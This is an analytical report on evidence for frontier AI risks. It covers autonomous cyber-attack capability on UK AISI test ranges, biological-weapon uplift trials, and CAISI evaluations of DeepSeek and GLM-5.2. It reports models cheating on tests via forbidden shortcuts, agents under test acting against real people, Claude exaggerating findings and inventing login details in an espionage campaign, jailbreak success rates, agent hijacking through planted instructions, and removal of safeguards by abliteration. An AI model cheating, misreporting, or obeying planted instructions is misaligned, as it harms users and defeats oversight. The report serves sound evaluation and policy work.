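The figure that travelled furthest from the report was a doubling time of eight months. If a model's time horizon starts at H0 and doubles every d months, its horizon after t months is:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

If the horizon doubles every eight months, it doubles 2.25 times in 18 months, which multiplies it by about 4.8. A one-hour horizon would therefore grow to nearly five hours.

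In the body of the report, the institute called eight months an estimated upper bound, meaning that the true doubling time could be shorter, but the summary left that out. The published endpoints are too vague to confirm the figure. If task length grew from exactly ten minutes to exactly an hour in 30 months, it doubled roughly every 12 months. An eight-month doubling time would require a starting point well under ten minutes or an endpoint well over an hour, and the institute's wording allows for both. The summary also described "performance in some areas" as doubling, but the institute measured the length of tasks, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

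In February 2026 the institute revised its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At that rate a horizon grows about 14-fold in 18 months, compared with 4.8-fold under the earlier estimate. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded even this faster trend.

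The institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If that task length doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach about 40 minutes half a year later. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, instead completed all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt, and each would take an expert at least eight hours.

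The exact numbers were uncertain, partly because the institute had timings of human experts for just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It had few human timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. It also fitted the trend to a small number of models, although leaving out any one of them still gave an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for general software tasks, a related skill, implied a similar figure of 4.2 months.

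The institute also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This kept results comparable over the years but understated what newer models could do. Without the limit, the newer models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a horizon. The tests therefore provide good evidence of the trend's direction but not of its current speed, because they are now too easy for the best models.

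### From a weak network to a hardened one

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, when Anthropic announced it. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute thought the attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across its ten attempts, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

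Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck on the range's ordinary office systems, so the failure is little evidence that it can't attack industrial systems. A newer version of the model later finished both ranges.

These networks were small and weakly defended, and their builders had deliberately left a way in. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, which had stronger protections and no deliberate way in. The security firm SpecterOps and Britain's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), helped build it. During that time, the institute suspended its most dangerous cyber tests for several weeks after agents under test acted against real people. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

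UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models took control of the target in every run they completed.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
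| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With so few runs, luck could easily explain some of these differences, such as Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six. But a model with a true success rate much below 80% would be very unlikely to succeed in 12 out of 12 runs.

The institute had expected the range to last much longer. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" its new tests the first time (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The five-hour run in the headline was the fastest and cost about $50. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the slightly older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

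Testers also saw both models form hypotheses about the systems they were tested on, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in the institute's earlier ranges. Skilled security researchers work this way, whereas novices depend on known techniques.

The comparison with human hackers is still incomplete. Some news coverage compared the five hours the model took to pass the test with the five months the institute took to build it, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that these are different tasks. A proper comparison would put a team of human hackers in the same network. The institute also could not say exactly how much harder Zero Energy was than The Last Ones.

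Cheating could also inflate scores. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in an earlier UK AISI study sometimes used forbidden shortcuts to reach the flag, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A shortcut that exploits a quirk of the test isn't evidence that a model can hack a company. But real attackers don't follow rules, so a model's readiness to look for an easier way in is still a concern.

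### Nobody was watching the network

UK AISI cautioned in April that its tests did not account for a good security team, which would notice and stop some break-ins. Its test ranges had no active defenders and few defensive tools at the time, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

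Zero Energy answered only part of the objection. It ran automated protection software on its machines, but there was no person or AI system to respond to an alert. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, listed several other conditions that helped the models:

- The testers had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, because it worked poorly inside a simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
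- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the designers had intended, almost as if an intruder already had a foothold.

The network also had no cloud services and no real users. Thesis9 noted that a smaller network like this has fewer ways in but is also easier to navigate.

The institute described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because attackers could spend more money than it did in the tests, build better software around the model or guide it themselves. That is a fair point about skill, but it doesn't address detection. A bigger budget may let a model try more things, which can set off more alarms.

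Outside evidence on AI's ability to evade detection is mixed at best. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, reports that the model scored 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evasion, against 51% for the older model. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The same model later solved Zero Energy. The two findings may not conflict, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy, which had no defenders, was not hardened in every sense.

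Simulations may also misrepresent the defences. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, observed that leading commercial protection products now contain AI components that make their own decisions, differ between vendors and are opaque to users. A model that gets past one product in a laboratory may fail against another.

The better reply to the objection that the tests had no defenders is that many organisations have none either. A small firm with old software and no security staff is more like The Last Ones than like a bank. In *Cyber chief*, a warning from November 2026, the NCSC complained that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed, and forecast AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. That forecast is an official judgement rather than a measurement. The lack of defenders mostly limits what the tests can show about well-protected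 targets, and gives other organisations little reason to feel safe.

### Whether attackers gain the skill

UK AISI tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. In public use, these safeguards make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in the company's own tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep trying after a refusal, and UK AISI reported in late 2025 that it could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

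Safeguards matter much less for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can remove them. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) tested a range of models on 1,849 harmful requests for the data company Scale AI. The leading open-weight model gave answers that broke the rules 44% of the time. The rate was under 16% for every leading closed model and under 1% for the best two.

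In late 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that open models trailed closed models in general ability by four to eight months. If the gap in cyber skill is similar, which the institute did not establish, then safeguards on the best models delay attackers by months rather than years. The institute argued that this delay is valuable because defenders can use it to prepare. The delay also explains why the British and American institutes jointly tested a Chinese model's cyber skills in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

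The Zero Energy tests showed what a model could do by itself, but the institute did not measure uplift, which is how much access to the model would help a human attacker. For a novice, uplift may be nearly the same as what the model can do alone, because a model that needs only a goal leaves little for the person to do. A skilled criminal group might instead work faster and at lower cost. An uplift study on the same range could settle how much each would gain.

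Without such a study, the case depends on reports of actual attacks. The most important report of 2025 came from Anthropic, which said in November that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few key decisions. It also said that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details.

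Security researchers complained that they could check very little of this. Anthropic named no victims and left out the technical traces that security companies usually publish so that others can look for the same intruder. Only Anthropic had the full record of what Claude did. It also had mixed incentives, because the story was embarrassing for a company that sells itself on safety but advertised how capable its product was.

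If accurate, the account is good evidence that a serious attacker chose to use a leading model and got some results. It does not show that the model made the group more effective, because a state-backed group can break into organisations without AI and nobody knows how this one would have done with its usual tools. It also cannot explain why the two governments renamed their institutes, since both had already done so by June.

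Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treated Anthropic's account as the start of a shift, calling the operation it described the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. It added that suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August, but it presented neither the attackers' identity nor their use of the tools as confirmed. The consultancy, which sells work on AI for attack and defence to the US government, concluded that the United States must speed up such work.

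Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, agreed that attackers use AI to write better phishing messages, copy websites and run some parts of an attack. But he had seen no rise in attacks through flaws unknown to the software's maker, where a model capable of original research should make the most difference. He attributed this to criminals wanting easy money, which old flaws still provide. Real attacks are also much simpler than most capture-the-flag puzzles, so a high score on the puzzles may measure a skill that criminals seldom need.

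Sanabria's argument weakens the link between test scores and present harm, but he recognised that it offers less reassurance about the future. If a model can carry out a whole attack cheaply, it becomes the easy option, and he expected criminals to adopt it quickly once it was useful enough. The argument also applies less to spies, who want a particular target and can't move on to an easier one.

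### Defenders have the same models

A model that finds a weakness can help whoever runs the system to fix it. Over two weeks, UK AISI staff used several leading models to look for configuration errors in a test copy of the institute's own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Anthropic applied the same idea on a larger scale when it announced Mythos Preview and launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

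Epoch AI reported that sceptics took the announcement as a sign of exaggeration and pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The match is a reasonable objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it doesn't make either model less capable. It also suggests that a government can't contain the problem by dealing with one company.

Models seem to be less useful for the daily work of spotting intruders. SecurityBrief reported that when the security company Simbian tested models on real records of computer activity instead of written questions, they fell well short of working as defenders on their own. Simbian has a commercial interest in this result because it sells AI tools for security teams, but the result suggests that success in attack tests doesn't necessarily carry over to defence.

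An attacker also needs to find only one way in, while a defender has to find the weakness, write or wait for a fix, and install it on every affected machine, often without interrupting a hospital or a factory. A model can speed up finding weaknesses much more than installing fixes. Over a longer period, defenders may still benefit more, because a fixed flaw stays fixed and they can test their software before releasing it. The danger is greatest in the months after attackers gain a new ability and before most organisations have caught up.

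A testing institute could plausibly reduce this harm by giving developers and defenders earlier warning. UK AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, before its release. OpenAI told The Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk cyber requests and extra checks on customers who wanted fewer restrictions. When the results came out on 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* called on organisations to respond.

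The sequence of a test, a warning and then action matches the mechanism that the founding papers described in 2023. But OpenAI had its own evidence and had placed the model in its highest category of cyber risk, a judgement that the British results supported. The public record does not show which safeguards, if any, OpenAI would have left out without the institute's test.

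## Evidence that AI helps people make biological and chemical weapons

Testers can't have anyone make a biological or chemical weapon to see whether AI helps, so they rely on substitutes, such as exam questions and laboratory work with harmless materials. By December 2026, AI had clearly helped novices on computer-based tests. In the largest laboratory trial, novices with AI completed the work no more often than novices without it, but the trial was too small to rule out that AI doubled their success rate.

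### Why small trials settle little

Uplift is the difference between two chances of completing the same task:

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success with the internet alone)

Testers estimate the chances of success with and without AI by randomly dividing volunteers into two groups. Suppose 8 of 60 novices succeed with AI and 4 of 60 succeed without it. The success rates are 13.3% and 6.7%, so the estimated uplift is about 6.7 percentage points. It would be fair to report that AI doubled the success rate.

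It could also be luck. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary between repeats of the trial, is:

√(0.133 × 0.867 ÷ 60 + 0.067 × 0.933 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.054

The standard error is 5.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors in each direction, runs from roughly −4 to 17 points. The trial's results are consistent both with AI slightly hindering novices and with AI making them several times more likely to succeed.

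Success is rare, so two or three unusually capable people in one group can change the result. Testers would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 6.7% to 13.3%.

Developers often report uplift as a ratio, which is 2 in this example. Ratios can make small changes look large, as when a rise from 1% to 5% is described as fivefold but adds only four percentage points. How much that increase matters depends on how many people try to make a weapon, which no trial measures.

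### From exam questions to novices

The main kinds of evidence differ in how close they come to the event that governments fear. The table starts with the most remote.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer tests | What the model knows | Any person using the model |
| Laboratory troubleshooting tests | Whether the model can find the fault in a described experiment | Someone who can describe the fault and carry out the repair |
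| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' opinion of how much the model would help | A comparison with people who don't have it |
| Written trials with novices | How much better novices answer or plan with AI | The physical work |
| Laboratory trials with novices | Whether novices complete practical tasks | Getting materials, and making and using a weapon |

Models do best on the tests that least resemble the work of making a weapon. UK AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best models beat specialists by up to 60% on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, and by up to 90% on laboratory troubleshooting. By May 2025, Anthropic was learning little from one widely used virology test because even its previous model had beaten the experts' average score of 22%.

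How AI models compare with people depends a good deal on the test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. Every OpenAI model it compared, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average on one set of virology problems. But on 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, every model scored below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates.

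OpenAI had seven biosecurity specialists each spend three to five hours red-teaming a version of the model that would not refuse their requests. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried, and thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They also found that it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. Nobody in the exercise worked without the model for comparison, so the results are informed opinion about uplift rather than a measurement of it.

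*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is strong evidence that AI helps novices with written and computer-based work. Almost 90% of the participants said that safeguards gave them little difficulty.

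Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which weakens the comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices sometimes made the answers worse.

### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic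 sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. They had safety training but no teaching in the techniques.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from roughly −9 to 6. People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

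Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

Other results suggested AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% without. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, even though the test looked only for improvement, which makes the standard easier to meet. The difference did meet the standard among people who attended nearly every session, but leaving out the others weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these results overlap,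 since anyone who starts a task is more likely to reach every later step. A statistical model that the researchers added afterwards pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the organisers supplied a working laboratory and split the work into separate tasks. But it may have understated how much AI could help a determined attacker, who could take longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better than the participants did. Of the participants with AI, 40% never showed a model a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

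The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of people with AI would complete the core tasks. The 17 virologists expected 40%, about eight times the true figure. Expert red-teaming relies on similar judgement, so these errors are a reason to trust it less.

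Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how gains in skill would affect the risk of harm. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the result. They would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI increased success from 5% to 25%. They therefore expected a fivefold increase in success to only about double the risk. These estimates are guesses, but no trial can measure the chance of such an outbreak.

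Better evidence is expensive and slow to gather. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), and companies released four new leading models while it was running. METR proposed running a trial every six months to check the faster tests, and suggested that AI institutes could do this. The trial's funders included the industry body Frontier Model Forum and the charity Sentinel Bio.

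### Bad advice or unpractised hands

Models that outscored experts on tests gave novices little help in the laboratory. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it let them watch someone do the work. OpenAI's specialists also thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skill and judgement.

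Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity group that writes many of the tests, think people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. More than half of the novices without AI in the Active Site study managed to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a similar surprise in a 2024 pilot with eight people, who all did well on basic laboratory tasks whether or not they had AI. Both results suggest that novices can learn more by themselves than experts assume. If so, the danger from novices is greater, but AI may add less to it.

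The best evidence that bad advice was part of the problem comes from the participants' notebooks. Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials for one core task asked for the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so a lack of practical skill looked like the obstacle. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that many had also asked for several wrong materials. In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 people could therefore have succeeded, and 41% of them did, compared with 21% of the 56.

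The 41% is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. But the explanation fits the fact that this was the only one of the five tasks in which people with AI succeeded less often than people without it. The task depended heavily on analysis that a model could do on a computer, but the models often got it wrong, and a novice had little chance of noticing.

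Improvements in newer models matter more if bad advice was what held people back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. This suggests a new trial would find more uplift, though how much depends on how many people would fail at the practical work even with good advice. The forecasters expected only a small change. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026.

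Novices may also be the wrong people to study. In a written trial in 2026, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although graders judged even the best plans not fully workable. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Gounder (2026) described five cases that the company had found among its users, all involving scientists. These cases are evidence that trained people bring worrying questions to AI, but they don't show that anyone meant harm or got further than they would have without AI. A laboratory trial with experts would be more informative, but METR expects it to be much harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit.

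### Safeguards for a risk nobody had demonstrated

Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide on safeguards before the laboratory trial was over. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, described in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic's policy requires these protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education get, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not determined that Opus 4 was such a model, but the policy also requires the protections when the company has not yet established that a model is far enough below the threshold.

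Some of the evidence came from an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for plans written with the internet alone, and every participant made at least one critical mistake. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, reviewed seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a trial of human uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's performance.

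That is an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic's threat analysis had treated anything up to 2.8 times as acceptable, but the company considered the result too close to that limit to be reassuring. The analysis had also set a threshold for significant additional risk, at five times or 80 percentage points. The trial could not have reached either figure, because the comparison group averaged 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, a difference of 75 points.

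The other results were mixed. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the 27 that would have caused concern, but passed Anthropic's upper threshold on one of two long virology tasks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said of the decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky."

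The laboratory trial, whose models included Opus 4, later put the upper limit on uplift at 2.62 times, also below 2.8. This is somewhat reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but the trial covered only part of the work of making a weapon.

OpenAI made a similar decision to add safeguards when it released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but its earlier models had been close to the threshold and this one was slightly better. An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) thought releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI gave the same explanation for GPT-5.

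Both companies were asking whether they could exclude a serious risk. Lutnick's word in June, "demonstrable", implies the different question of whether anyone can show that the risk exists. In the invented trial, the interval for uplift runs from −4 to 17 points. Suppose that an uplift of 10 points would be serious. A company that adds safeguards unless it can exclude 10 points would have to add them. With the same data, an official who acts only when the evidence excludes zero would have no reason to act. A smaller trial would make this disagreement more likely, because its wider interval would be more likely to include both zero and 10.

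Taking precautions against a danger that can't be ruled out makes sense when the possible harm is very large and the safeguards impose a fairly small burden. Anthropic called a biological attack a low-probability, high-impact scenario and pointed out that a virus can spread far beyond its first target. But safeguards can also flag harmless conversations. In a deliberately difficult test, about a third of the conversations that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged as dangerous were not. It can also be hard to know when to stop taking precautions, because no practical trial can rule out every serious possibility. The same reasoning can apply to risks other than weapons, and British ministers had used it in 2023 to justify investigating the risk of losing control of AI.

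"Demonstrable" could also mean that people can test for a risk, whether or not they have done so. The Active Site trial showed that they can test for biological uplift. On this more generous reading, Lutnick was choosing risks that CAISI could measure, which is a sensible way for a testing body to set priorities, but calling a risk demonstrable would not indicate how large it is. Anthropic praised the testing that both institutes had done before its releases and said that governments know more about what hostile groups are planning, but it did not say what the institutes had found.

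### Chemistry

Lutnick's list also included chemical weapons, but there is less public evidence about them. OpenAI concentrated on biology because the possible harm is greater, and used the biology results to judge chemical risk. Anthropic's new filters at first covered only biological weapons.

The American institute's main public contribution was DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI published it on 28 October 2026, almost 17 months after Lutnick's statement. By then the institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale AI developed DualChem with the institute under an agreement announced in February 2025, and said the government had chosen chemistry as the subject.

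Scale tested about 30 models. They typically got about half of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to know how much the models could help a novice, but these scores can't measure that because the models answered the questions by themselves.

The results on safeguards are more useful. Models answered most of the questions they recognised as possibly dangerous. The researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

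## Evidence that Chinese models are a security risk

The Action Plan told CAISI to test Chinese models, and the institute published an evaluation of DeepSeek ten weeks later, on 30 September 2025. No American agency had previously done a thorough comparison of the company's models with leading American ones, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, an advisory firm, said the spread of Chinese models was "like Huawei on steroids". Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped the evaluation would win votes for a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices.

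Calling a model a security risk may mean that criminals can easily misuse it, that attackers can easily turn it against its user, that it repeats a government's propaganda, or that its developer hid a backdoor in it. CAISI's evidence was about the first three. In early 2025, Semafor had already compared DeepSeek with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which suggests the fourth, because the United States and other countries banned Huawei's equipment over fears of hidden risks.

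### Seven models and 19 benchmarks

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models: GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes 19 benchmarks, or standard tests. Some were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies. According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), CAISI ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models instead of using the company's online service. The results therefore apply to the models themselves, not to how DeepSeek handles its customers' data.

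The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 74% and V3.1 solved 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the gap was about one point, according to scores CAISI published later.

CAISI also tested the models against jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model answers when it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

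Agent hijacking is an attack on an AI agent's user. The attacker plants instructions in emails, web pages or documents that the agent reads while it works, hoping it will follow them. CAISI tested for this with AgentDojo, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). Researchers at ETH Zurich developed AgentDojo, which gives an agent simulated tools for tasks such as office work, travel booking and banking. According to NIST, CAISI had earlier used it to test an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so CAISI did not design the method to make Chinese models look bad.

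Agents running on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

### From ratios to rates

As with uplift, a ratio alone doesn't reveal how often a model fails. The rates in the full 69-page report, some of which Ticong and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* passed on, are more informative:

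| What the model did | DeepSeek | American models | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to hand over two-factor login codes when attacked | R1: 37% | 4% | About 9 | 33 points |
| Sent phishing emails when attacked | V3.1: 48% | Leading model: 0% | Undefined | 48 points |
| Answered malicious requests under a common jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | 8% | About 12 | 86 points |
| Agreed with misleading party talking points in English | V3.1: 5% | 2–3% | About 2 | 2–3 points |
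| Agreed with misleading party talking points in Chinese | V3.1: 12% | 2–3% | 4–6 | 9–10 points |

The differences in security are large by either measure. CAISI reported that DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models, but that ratio makes the difference sound much larger than it was in English, where the gap for V3.1 was two or three percentage points.

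CAISI also calculated the 12-fold figure against two closed models, GPT-5 and Opus 4. It reported separately that gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, left out these details when it repeated that DeepSeek agents were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as their American "counterparts". It also gave no rate for either group.

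Ratios also shrink when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At CAISI's rates for stealing login codes, an attacker who tried five times would succeed at least once 90% of the time against R1 and 18% of the time against the American models. With 50 attempts, the chances would be almost 100% and 87%. This calculation treats each attempt as independent, which probably overstates the attacker's chances, since a model that ignores a planted instruction once will often ignore it again. But an attacker who can vary the instruction gets closer to those figures. CAISI's rates don't measure how often criminals try to hijack agents.

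### Attackers who keep trying

In a public competition, the security company Gray Swan invited participants to hijack 13 leading models that were working as coding assistants, operating computers or using other tools. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts, and at least one attack succeeded against each model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. CAISI and UK AISI helped analyse the results.

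American models were therefore vulnerable too, but a model counted as vulnerable if just one of many thousands of attacks succeeded. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was much less common. A company choosing a model for an agent that reads its email would have good reason to consider these differences, even though none of the models would make the agent safe.

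By July 2026 a Chinese model was resisting hijacking much better. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, had released the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 16 June. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers hid 31 publicly known hijacking attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. None succeeded against GLM-5.2.

Z.ai could have prepared for known attacks, so CAISI also used an automated system to find new ones suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This harder test covered only one malicious task and one way of planting the instructions, and CAISI said only that the model was "probably" more robust than its open-weight rivals. Even so, the result counts against treating weak security as a feature of Chinese AI in general. Three DeepSeek models had weak security in 2025, but a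 model from another Chinese company was less vulnerable nine months later.

### Safeguards that anyone can remove

The jailbreak results matter most to a business that offers a model to the public and wants it to refuse dangerous requests. They matter less for criminal misuse, because a criminal can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy, as CAISI acknowledged in its GLM-5.2 assessment. One way to do this is abliteration, which alters the model so that it stops refusing.

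The same is true of gpt-oss. So for a determined criminal, the important difference is whether anyone can download a model or a company keeps it on its own servers. DeepSeek's 94% is a fair warning to businesses, but it doesn't show that a Chinese open-weight model is more dangerous when criminals use it than an equally capable American one.

Other people can also add protections to an open model. Ticong reported that Huawei and Zhejiang University had produced a version of R1 that, according to Huawei, blocked nearly all common threats.

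GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of CAISI's 30 clearly malicious hacking requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But when CAISI asked it to work as an agent and develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without openly malicious framing, it never refused in 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

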